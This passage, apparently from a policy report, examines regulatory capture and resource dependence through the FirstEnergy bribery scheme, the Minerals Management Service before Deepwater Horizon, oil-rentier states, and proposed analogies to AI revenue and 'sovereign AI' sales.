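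Most of the large holding companies refused to register until they lost in the Supreme Court in 1938. In 1946 the court also upheld the break-up clause. The SEC usually let companies propose how to divide themselves, then held hearings and imposed changes where necessary. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The break-up was slower than Standard Oil's but went further, because the law limited what the successors could own and assigned an agency to enforce those limits.

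Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Melnyk and Lamb (2006), in *PUHCA's Gone*, note that the SEC itself had first recommended repeal about 25 years earlier because it believed the law had outlived its purpose. A captured agency might recommend repeal, but an honest one might too, since companies by then had to disclose far more about their finances. The repeal also removed a lesser-known rule that banned registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from contributing, directly or indirectly, to political campaigns, including those for state office.

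### Ohio's House Bill 6

FirstEnergy, a utility holding company in Akron, Ohio, had a subsidiary whose nuclear power plants were losing money. It sought federal help without success, then turned to the state. It admitted what it did next in a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, which suspended a criminal charge against the company.

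Larry Householder, a state representative, wanted to become speaker of the Ohio House. Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy and its nuclear subsidiary paid more than $59 million to Generation Now, a non-profit group that he controlled. Such groups, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, generally don't have to reveal their donors. FirstEnergy sent some of the money through another 501(c)(4), which it funded entirely. It had set up that group in Delaware to make it harder for outsiders to get information about the group.

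The money helped Householder's chosen candidates win seats in 2018, and in January 2019 the House elected him speaker. In April he introduced House Bill 6, which FirstEnergy had helped to draft. The version enacted that July gave the nuclear plants about $150 million a year for seven years, or just over $1 billion. Households would have paid up to 85 cents a month, so each could save only about $10 a year by defeating the bill. The companies stood to gain about $17 for every dollar they gave Generation Now.

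FirstEnergy also wanted a "decoupling" clause, which fixed part of its income at the level of 2018, a year of high electricity sales. Suppose one of its utilities collected $500 million for distributing power in 2018, and a 5% fall in sales later cut that to $475 million. Under the clause, customers would have to make up the missing $25 million. Decoupling can be good policy because it stops a utility from losing money when customers save energy, but House Bill 6 ended the state's energy-efficiency programmes.

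Generation Now received about nine-tenths of the money after Householder had introduced the bill. Some of the money paid for advertisements to make legislators feel safe voting for the bill. When an executive at the nuclear subsidiary wanted more blue skies on the group's website, a FirstEnergy executive replied, "you're just the bank for these spots". He explained that if the company asked for changes, it would own both the advertisements and the criticism of them.

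Opponents then tried to put the law to a referendum. According to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*, authorities said the group's backers spent $38 million on a dirty-tricks campaign to keep the referendum off the ballot. If that failed, Householder planned to pass a bill declaring the charge a tax, because Ohio doesn't allow referendums on taxes. The opponents didn't collect enough signatures.

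### The regulator's consulting contract

Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for a group of large industrial electricity users, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. FirstEnergy was also paying his consulting companies. In 2015 it agreed to increase those payments in exchange for the group dropping its opposition to a settlement over FirstEnergy's rates. By January 2019 it had paid his companies more than $22 million.

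The last $4,333,333 arrived on 2 January 2019. It covered all the consulting fees due until 2024, though FirstEnergy was not legally required to pay them early. Soon after, the governor chose Randazzo to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulated FirstEnergy's local companies. FirstEnergy admitted that it made the payment in return for his help as chairman.

Randazzo helped with House Bill 6. FirstEnergy was also worried about a requirement to file a rate case in 2024, which would fully review what its Ohio utilities could charge. It expected to lose revenue and wanted a fix for what it called "the Ohio hole". In November 2019, under Randazzo's leadership, the commission removed the filing requirement.

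This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than any of the oil industry cases. FirstEnergy's messages show what it wanted and why it paid. Whether the nuclear subsidy went against the public interest is debatable, because the plants produced electricity without carbon emissions. It is much harder to argue that customers were better off without a review of their rates. The evidence for capture still has a gap, because Randazzo might have made some of the same decisions without the money. Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, reports that he already wanted to end Ohio's efficiency standard, but adds that paying an official for something he already favours can still be unlawful.

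### How the payments came out

Ohio had several safeguards that might have revealed the scheme. Its official advocate for utility customers opposed House Bill 6 but had no access to Generation Now's bank records. Campaign reports didn't show where the group's money came from. Officials had to file ethics disclosures, but the Ohio Attorney General alleges that false ones helped conceal the payments. Inside FirstEnergy, Randazzo's invoices bypassed the usual approval limits. The utilities commission was the least able to expose the scheme because Randazzo, its chairman, had taken the money.

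The FBI got much of its information from people involved in the fight over the bill. Dave Greenspan, a Republican legislator, reported that Householder had pressured him to support it. A consultant working for the referendum campaign reported that Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the state Republican Party, had offered him money for inside information. The consultant then recorded their conversations for the FBI. Investigators also obtained bank records and text messages by subpoena.

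Agents arrested Householder, Borges and three others in July 2020. FirstEnergy fired its chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, that October. Randazzo resigned in November, after agents searched his home and FirstEnergy disclosed the $4.3 million payment, as TribLive reported. A court stopped the nuclear charge before it reached customers' bills, and legislators repealed the subsidy and the decoupling clause in March 2021.

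A federal jury convicted Householder and Borges in 2023. The judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. In April 2026 the Supreme Court left both convictions in place, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026). Householder's lawyer told WOSU Public Media that he would go back to seeking a presidential pardon.

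Randazzo died in 2024 while facing state and federal charges. Jones and Dowling deny wrongdoing. At their state trial, Jones's lawyer argued that FirstEnergy had paid Randazzo for legal services for years, and that he wasn't a public official when the company authorised the payment (WYSU, a public radio station, 2026). Jon Husted, a former lieutenant governor, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for somebody else to get the job. The jurors asked the judge whether a bribe could come before a person had applied for a post. They failed to agree after nine days, and the judge declared a mistrial in March 2026.

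In June a grand jury reindicted Jones and Dowling on a combined 22 counts, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). The attorney general said that 10 of the 12 jurors at the first trial had favoured conviction, News From The States reported. The attorney general's successor expected the retrial to start in the autumn, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). Jones and Dowling also face a federal racketeering charge from January 2025, which had no trial date as of June 2026.

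FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty under its federal agreement and $20 million to settle with the state. In November 2025 the utilities commission ordered it to pay another $250 million, according to WYSU's *State wraps up its case in FirstEnergy trial* (2026). If the law had survived, the subsidy would have been worth more than four times the federal penalty, though by then the nuclear business had left FirstEnergy through bankruptcy.

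E&E News' *FirstEnergy says it paid millions for political favors* compares FirstEnergy's agreement with one that Commonwealth Edison, the company Insull built in Chicago, signed a year earlier over its lobbying in Illinois.

Prosecutors also required FirstEnergy to publish its payments to 501(c)(4) groups every quarter and to state publicly that the scheme would have been impossible without such a group. The publication requirement was due to last three years and applied only to FirstEnergy. Other companies, including AI developers, can still give to many such groups without telling the public.

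## The Minerals Management Service and the Deepwater Horizon disaster

The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling from 1982 to 2010, both policed the oil companies and collected billions of dollars from them. This gave it a conflict of interest even when all its staff were honest, whereas the conflict at Ohio's utilities commission came from a chairman who took a company's money.

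James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service after an official inquiry found that oil companies were underpaying royalties, the share of the oil's value that they owe the government. The agency leased tracts of seabed and collected the royalties. Watt also made it responsible for safety on the rigs.

If a well produces 50,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the royalty is 18.75%, the government receives $750,000 a day. An order to stop work for ten days would delay $7.5 million in royalties, and nobody could prove afterwards that the order had prevented an accident.

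### Why revenue and speed came first

By 2010 the agency was collecting $13 billion a year, 95% of what the Interior Department took in, according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). Its own budget was about $350 million. Its offshore programme had roughly 900 staff to oversee leases covering more than 40 million acres. In the Gulf of Mexico, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities, or about 55 each, while on the Pacific coast five inspectors covered 23 facilities.

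Permit review was an even tighter bottleneck. The New Orleans district office handled 25% to 30% of all drilling permits for the Gulf and had only one drilling engineer to review them. He reviewed several hundred permits a year, according to the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the disaster. At 400 a year, he would have had less than five hours for each. The law also gave the department only 30 days to decide on a company's exploration plan.

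Meanwhile the industry was moving into much deeper water, where pressures are higher and repairs are harder. By 2009 about 80% of the Gulf's oil came from deep water. Most of the agency's rules still treated all offshore wells alike, and its staff routinely granted deepwater operators exemptions, mostly from equipment-testing rules.

The oil companies did not have to do anything improper for this to happen. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that American political and social preferences had gradually shifted towards producing more oil and away from environmental and drilling safety. On this view, the agency was doing what elected politicians wanted. But the industry helped shape what they wanted. In 2001 an energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney met privately with oil and gas executives, then reported that environmental and permitting rules were causing delays.

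### Gifts and job offers

Companies could pay royalties in oil instead of cash, and the agency's most notorious office, in Denver, sold that oil on the market. The office had no role in safety. In July 2006 the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General began investigating a confidential source's claim that the Denver staff were too close to the oil companies.

The inspector general reported in 2008 that nearly a third of the office's staff had socialised with and taken gifts from companies they did business with. The Center for Effective Government quotes his description of "a culture of ethical failure". Two employees had accepted gifts at least 135 times. Some staff also did paid outside work, used drugs and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The department closed the programme soon afterwards.

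A second report, in May 2010, found that some safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips, fishing trips and tickets to sports events from companies they inspected. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company, and found no violations. Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, when the agency dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting a gift.

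The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Many inspectors had worked on the platforms they now inspected. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who ran the agency until the spill, testified that inspectors and rig crews often grew up in the same places and trained at the same universities (Oil & Gas Journal, *Watching Government*, 2010). This is what Carpenter and Moss mean by cultural capture, and a ban on gifts would not remove it.

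Senior staff also took industry jobs. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the head of a watchdog group told Congress that a former director of the agency had joined an industry trade association about 14 months after leaving.

The evidence suggests that the misconduct in these findings did not cause the disaster, although it was serious enough that many people assumed it had. The New Orleans office, not the Lake Charles or Denver office, supervised BP's well. The industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes the chief counsel's conclusion that his team found no evidence that ethical lapses played any role in the blowout.

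### Rules that the industry wrote

The industry's influence on the content of the rules was more important. Two weeks after the blowout, the agency issued a regulation on controlling pressure in deepwater wells. *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* (Eilperin and Higham, 2010) reported that the agency had adopted an industry text rather than write its own, as it had done dozens of times before.

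Many of these texts came from the American Petroleum Institute, which sets technical standards and is also the industry's main lobbying group. Copying them was legal and often sensible, because Congress had told federal agencies in 1995 to use private technical standards where practical, and most of the engineers who understood deepwater drilling worked for oil companies. But an agency that can't write a standard will also have trouble judging one. The National Commission thought the institute's safety standards had fallen from the industry's best practice to what almost every operator could easily manage.

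In 1991 the Minerals Management Service considered requiring every operator to adopt a formal system for identifying and controlling hazards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote a voluntary version, and the agency let companies choose whether to follow it. In 2009 the agency proposed making four parts of such a system compulsory. BP wrote that it did not support "extensive, prescriptive regulations" and that voluntary programmes were working well. The agency had not finished the rule when BP's well blew out seven months after that letter.

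Industry standards could also be stricter than what companies did. The agency's rules required operators to follow the institute's practice for inspecting blowout preventers, the stacks of huge valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. That meant taking the device apart every three to five years, which could take 90 days or more. Deepwater rigs rented for around $500,000 a day, so 90 idle days would lose a rig's owner about $45 million. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, chose to monitor the equipment's condition instead. Major parts of the rig's blowout preventer had gone almost ten years without certification. A government inspector visited the rig on 1 April 2010 and recorded no violations.

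### How the well blew out

BP was drilling the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, with Transocean's rig and crew and cement from Halliburton. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud holds back the oil and gas. By mid-April BP had found oil and wanted to seal the well and return later to begin production. It planned to cement the bottom, replace much of the mud with lighter seawater and then set a second cement plug higher up. Until that plug was in place, only the cement at the bottom would keep the oil and gas out of the well.

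On 20 April the crew checked the cement with a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flows in. The readings repeatedly showed that oil or gas was entering. The crew assumed that the cement was sound, looked for other explanations until they found one they could accept, and went on removing drilling mud. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, killing 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf.

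The government's rules did not require BP to test its cement mixture or to run a negative-pressure test, and they did not explain how to read the results of one. Agency staff collected BP's predictions of underground pressure without reviewing them. Some had noticed risks in the well's design but thought their job was only to check compliance, and one feared being held responsible if his advice caused problems.

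One rule that did apply required the upper cement plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On 16 April BP asked to put it about 3,000 feet down, which meant removing far more mud first, and gave its reasons in 40 words. An agency official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. He had spoken to BP and accepted that it needed the depth to install another piece of equipment, on which he had no training. He could approve an exception only if it was at least as safe as following the rule, but investigators could not establish what he had done to check.

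Laffont and Tirole's model describes this official fairly well. He had no independent way to tell whether BP's request was safe, so BP did not need to bribe him to get what it wanted.

### Company error, low budgets and influence

*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, calls a failure of industry management "the clear root cause" of the blowout. BP had no formal process for checking late changes to its procedures. Halliburton may have pumped the cement before it had a test result showing the mixture was stable. Transocean had suffered a very similar near-accident in the North Sea four months earlier and did not pass the lesson on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Many of the riskier choices saved time, though the commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money.

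The chief counsel added that more inspectors on the rig would not alone have prevented the blowout, which limits how much the agency's budget can be blamed for the disaster. The shortage of expertise probably mattered more, since a better-trained official might have asked why BP wanted to remove so much mud before adding a second barrier.

The commission said that the agency was not solely responsible for the weak rules, because the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight and funding. This finding groups lobbying with ordinary politics, but Carpenter and Moss's test requires separating them.

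The safety management rule is the most likely case of capture. The industry opposed it openly, and the agency left safety management voluntary for almost two decades. One of the four parts proposed in 2009 was a formal review of changes to equipment and procedures, which BP's team lacked in its last week on the well. However, BP already had such a review for changes in well design and had not extended it to drilling procedures, so it might have complied with a new rule just as narrowly. Capture therefore explains the missing rule reasonably well, but it explains the blowout less well.

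### Splitting the agency

On 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalty collection that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections and safety rules.

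The department also issued new rules requiring operators to carry out negative-pressure tests and submit their procedures in advance, although the government still did not specify how to conduct the test. The main reform required operators to have a safety management system, and for this the department made compulsory a voluntary standard written by the industry's own American Petroleum Institute. In 2016 the safety bureau added stricter requirements for blowout preventers and well control.

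The National Commission had wanted the reforms to secure regulators' "political autonomy" as well as their technical expertise. It recommended a safety authority whose director would have engineering experience and serve a fixed term that could outlast a president's. The department instead gave the leasing and safety bureaus separate directors, but both reported to the same assistant secretary, a political appointee.

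The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under policies written before the spill. A year later it criticised the bureau's leaders for starting reforms without completing them. Separating the functions had removed a conflict of interest but had not given the new bureau the skills or management it needed.

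In 2019 the safety bureau relaxed its 2016 rule. It let some operators test blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, and outside firms no longer needed the bureau's approval to certify equipment. The bureau said it had left 274 of the rule's 342 provisions unchanged. Oil companies had asked for looser rules, but President Trump had also openly ordered a review to encourage drilling, so the change could be evidence of corrosive capture or of a new government carrying out its policy. Either way, separating leasing from safety did not prevent it. President Biden's administration restored some requirements in 2023.

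### The merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ended the separation of leasing from safety by signing an order that combined the two bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office remains separate. The first Trump administration had considered a similar plan, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Office of Rep. Huffman, 2026).

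The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, took effect immediately but gives the new director nine months to settle the organisation's structure. It keeps existing safety rules in force and calls for a larger, more modern inspection programme. The department expects to save money by ending duplicate management and computer systems. It reports about 12,000 inspections a year for nearly 1,300 offshore structures, an average of about nine per structure.

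The department also argues that reviews of the disaster blamed mistakes by companies, not the way the old agency was organised. The reviews did blame the companies, but the commission also found that the agency had a financial incentive to promote drilling, and it called for fundamental reform of the regulators' structure. Keeping royalties separate deals with part of that problem, but the new body will still be responsible both for leasing more of the seabed and for stopping unsafe work there. The order says the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance".

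Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken safety oversight. Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office to examine it. In their letter, described in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Huffman), they objected that the administration proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while giving the new body more work on seabed minerals. It is too early to say whether safety has suffered. The staff cut may matter more than the merger, given how much trouble the old agency had with too few specialists.

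### Three other separations

The United States had already tried this remedy with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them until Congress abolished it in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and promotion. Congress gave the new regulator five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three to belong to the same party.

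Many of the staff moved to the new regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced it. The legal separation has lasted half a century, but it does not protect the commission from all political pressure. In 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners and ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

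Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and offshore safety when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated workplaces of all kinds. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and made the transfer in 1991.

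Under Cullen's reforms, an operator also has to submit a "safety case" identifying the major hazards on its installation and explaining how it controls them, and it can't operate until the regulator accepts the case. This makes the company produce information that an American official would have had to ask for. The regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad safety case. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, though better equipment and the industry's fear of another one must also have helped.

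Norway separated oil safety regulation from resource management without waiting for a new disaster. In January 2004 it moved safety from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. The directorate answered to the oil ministry and the new authority to the labour ministry. Workers' elected safety representatives can stop dangerous work, so the regulator has a source of information besides the companies' managers. Even so, Norway's auditor general found in 2019 that the authority had been too slow to use its stronger powers, including against the operator of the troubled Goliat platform. The authority now has a new name and also covers other offshore industries.

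In all three cases, the safety regulator either answered to a different political leader from the officials who promoted the industry or had its own commission. Britain's regulator also had many responsibilities outside oil, so its future did not depend on oil production. The American offshore bureaus stayed in one department under one assistant secretary. A secretary had separated them by signing an order, and 16 years later another could reunite them the same way, without a vote in Congress.

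## Oil-dependent states and what they suggest about AI revenue

Some governments depend on oil money, unlike the American government, which could have managed without what the Minerals Management Service collected. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) lists Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and four other countries where oil has at times supplied more than half of the state's revenue. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government relies largely on resource income rather than on taxing its population. Some writers expect AI to put other governments in the same position.

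Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in 1970, in a study mostly about Iran. He applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In a 1987 book edited with Giacomo Luciani, Hazem Beblawi added that the money must go directly to the state, and that only a few people help produce it while the rest spend or distribute it. Oil fits this definition well, but coffee doesn't, because thousands of farmers grow it and receive the money themselves.

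People often confuse the idea that rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens with the idea that the company supplying the money gains power over the government. Either can be true without the other. A dictator may ignore the public and also push the oil company around. An elected council may listen to voters and still fear losing its largest taxpayer. The idea about companies bears directly on regulatory capture, but most of the statistical research concerns citizens.

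### Rulers who need no taxpayers

Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year in a country of 5 million people. Without oil, it has to collect $2,000 per person in taxes, and people who pay that much may want a say in how officials spend it. If oil brings in $9 billion, the government needs only $200 per person. With even more oil revenue, it can also afford to buy off critics or hire more police.

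The case studies that Ross reviews mostly support this account. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had been powerful there. In Jordan, foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and demands for political representation grew. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Harsh taxation there had caused revolts instead.

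Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a 10-point scale of democracy with its fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier democracy score. Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. A country whose fuel exports equalled 45% of GDP, roughly the level in Nigeria and Kuwait, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than one with no fuel exports.

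Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits Beblawi's definition. Low taxes seemed to explain part of the result. When Ross controlled for the share of revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Military spending accounted for about 6% of it.

However, Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This matters because oil states differ from other countries in many ways that control variables may miss.

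Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based a 2011 study on that kind of comparison, using data back to 1800 for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that the resource curse did not exist, at least in this political sense.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data were of little use for measuring oil's effect. They also objected to studying resource-rich countries alone. If oil states rose from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while all other states rose from 40 to 70, someone who looked only at the oil states would think oil had done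 no harm.

Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross think the difference came from a change in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, which by one estimate raised the governments' share of profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross believe this income helped autocrats survive the spread of democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, though they say they cannot prove it.

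The size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the change. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they average over all countries, and other studies find that oil protects autocracies but has no average effect on democracies.

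Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In 2017 Lall corrected for missing data and got results that supported Andersen and Ross, but O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of political freedom. On balance, oil money has probably helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

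Jones Luong and Weinthal (2006), in *Rethinking the resource curse*, blame the curse on the concentration of wealth rather than the abundance of resources. Much of their work concerns oil-rich former Soviet countries, and they argue that it matters whether the state, domestic companies or foreign companies own the oil. A government that owns the oil can spend the proceeds without negotiating with anyone. If domestic companies own it, the government has to tax them, and both sides may want clear rules. In their account, Russia's private oil companies bargained with the state over a new tax code after the 1998 financial crisis. But in 2003 the authorities arrested the head of Yukos, one of the largest of these companies, and a state-owned rival later took over its main oil fields.

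### When the company has the upper hand

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign company is strongest before it invests. He called the later loss of power the "obsolescing bargain".

Suppose an oil field costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $300 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. The company needs about $150 million a year to recover its money with 8% interest. Before it starts, it can refuse any deal that leaves it less, so the government can take at most $150 million a year. Once the company has spent the $1 billion, it is better off staying for $10 million a year than leaving with nothing, so the government can demand nearly all of the $300 million.

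Vernon's theory explains the oil nationalisations of the 1970s well, but companies found ways to protect themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) compares two American copper companies that Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received none. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs elsewhere, cancelling investments and getting help from the American government.

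The theory works less well for manufacturing. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries. In industries where technology kept changing, the companies lost their bargaining power very slowly, and it could even grow. A government that seized a factory would not get the company's future designs. AI seems closer to these industries than to copper mining.

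Information also helped the oil companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now called BP managed disputes in Iran with complicated formulas for calculating royalties. The formulas let it negotiate over sums of money while avoiding more basic questions, such as who should control the oil. Governments still needed foreign experts after nationalising their oil, because foreign companies had taught local workers to operate the equipment but kept most engineering and research elsewhere.

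This history suggests that the two dangers tend to come at different times. While foreign companies kept most of the rent, they had great power over host governments, but oil had no clear effect on democracy. When governments took the rent, the companies lost much of that power and rulers depended less on their citizens.

### Norway and Venezuela

Norway discovered its first large oil field in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, compared with 22% for other businesses. Companies can deduct the costs of exploration and construction, so the state shares their losses as well as their profits. It also owns stakes in many of the fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer.

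Norway puts its net oil income into a fund that its parliament created in 1990. The fund invests only abroad and was worth around $2 trillion in late 2025. Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a guideline to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. In 2017 they lowered the assumed return from 4% to 3%.

At 3%, a $2 trillion fund allows $60 billion of spending a year. If the price of oil collapsed and the state's oil income fell from $50 billion to $20 billion, the fund would receive $30 billion less, but the next year's permitted spending would fall by only $0.9 billion. An oil company that threatened to stop production therefore could not force the government into sudden budget cuts. The fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget, so Norway still has to tax its citizens, and it taxes them heavily.

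Venezuela had some of the same devices. Its oil industry grew up under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, and lawyers for foreign oil companies helped draft the 1922 petroleum law, a clearer example of company power than any in the statistical studies. The bargain then shifted much as Vernon would have predicted. A 1943 law greatly raised the government's share of the profits, and in 1976 the state nationalised the industry. Venezuela was a democracy by then and held competitive elections for four decades while depending on oil revenue, which counts against the view that oil money always lets rulers ignore voters.

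In 1998 Venezuela set up a fund to save oil income in good years. President Hugo Chávez's government changed the rules for paying into the fund and then spent most of the money, reducing the balance from about $7 billion in 2001 to less than $1 billion two years later. After a strike that began in late 2002, the government dismissed some 18,000 employees of the state oil company, including many of its engineers and managers. Oil production fell from around 3 million barrels a day around 2000 to well under 1 million in 2020.

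Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before it had an oil industry. Before the First World War, it also passed laws that let private companies build hydroelectric plants only if they later handed the plants over to the state, so officials had already dealt with a problem similar to the one oil raised.

*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a formal model to explain why the order matters. If nothing limits leaders' power before the money arrives, they have little reason to create limits afterwards, because the money lets them do without cooperation that they would otherwise have had to make concessions to get. Comparing two countries can't prove this, particularly since Norway was also richer and had other successful industries. But the fate of Venezuela's fund shows that a spending rule is only as strong as the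 institutions that enforce it, and Norway's rule isn't even a law.

### Publishing the payments

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, announced by British prime minister Tony Blair in 2002, was a less ambitious remedy. In countries that join, oil and mining companies publish what they pay the government, the government publishes what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the two. If the companies report $500 million and the government reports $470 million, somebody has to explain the missing $30 million. A group of officials, companies and campaigners oversees the work in each country. More than 50 countries have joined.

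The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative has produced a lot of information but less evidence of better government. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2016) studied the first 16 countries to meet its requirements in full. On most measures of governance and economic development, those countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues (2017) were more positive, finding that corruption tended to worsen in mineral-rich countries but that membership gave some protection against this.

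Countries choose whether to join, so members may have differed from other countries from the start. The original rules also required members to disclose only payments. Those records could reveal that money had gone missing on its way to the treasury, but not that a contract was bad or that ministers had wasted the proceeds. The initiative now requires members to publish new contracts too, but it has little power over a government that stops cooperating. In 2017 it suspended Azerbaijan for restricting campaign groups, and Azerbaijan left.

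### The same theories applied to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called their version the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 series of essays. They argue that if AI can do most work, governments and companies will get their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in people. Their argument concerns rulers and citizens, not companies gaining power over regulators. AI could be worse than oil in one respect. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, clerks and police officers, who can refuse to obey, but a ruler whose machines did those jobs would not face that risk.

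Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also argue that governments living on taxes from AI would have less reason to look after citizens. They are worried about public finances as well, because most governments rely mainly on taxing work. They borrow a formula from Korinek and a colleague, Lee Lockwood, for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work responds to the tax. If ε is 1 and capital receives 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 80%, the limit falls to about 17%.

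Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text by which developers usually charge for their models. A 10% rate would raise 10 cents on a $1 bill. The tax would apply where people use a model, so countries with no AI companies could collect it too. It would help replace lost income taxes but also make governments more dependent on AI.

Under the proposal, cloud companies would count the tokens and report the tax due. This would give the hyperscalers a new kind of influence, because the government would rely on them to measure its revenue. Google, for example, would check the bills of Anthropic, in which it has invested.

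Neither argument fits the United States today. About five-sixths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the federal government still depends on people having jobs. AI companies and their suppliers also keep most of the rent from AI, as the oil companies did with oil before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, governments would have to capture much more of that rent before they could stop depending on their citizens. As a long-established democracy, the United States looks more like Norway than like the countries where oil has protected autocrats.

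Yew and colleagues make an argument about company power, comparing the oil companies' deals in the Middle East with today's sales of "sovereign AI", which technology companies market to governments as a way to become independent. Nvidia says every country needs it. The company sells the chips, trains local engineers to use its products and charges for business use of its software, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. A country with 10,000 chips would pay at least $45 million a year for the software. Yew and colleagues recommend checking whether a country is learning skills that work with any supplier's equipment or only how to operate one company's products.

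The comparison with oil is imperfect. Oil companies needed something that lay under the host country's soil, whereas AI companies bring the valuable part with them. This probably weakens a host government's position, because most countries can offer land and electricity.

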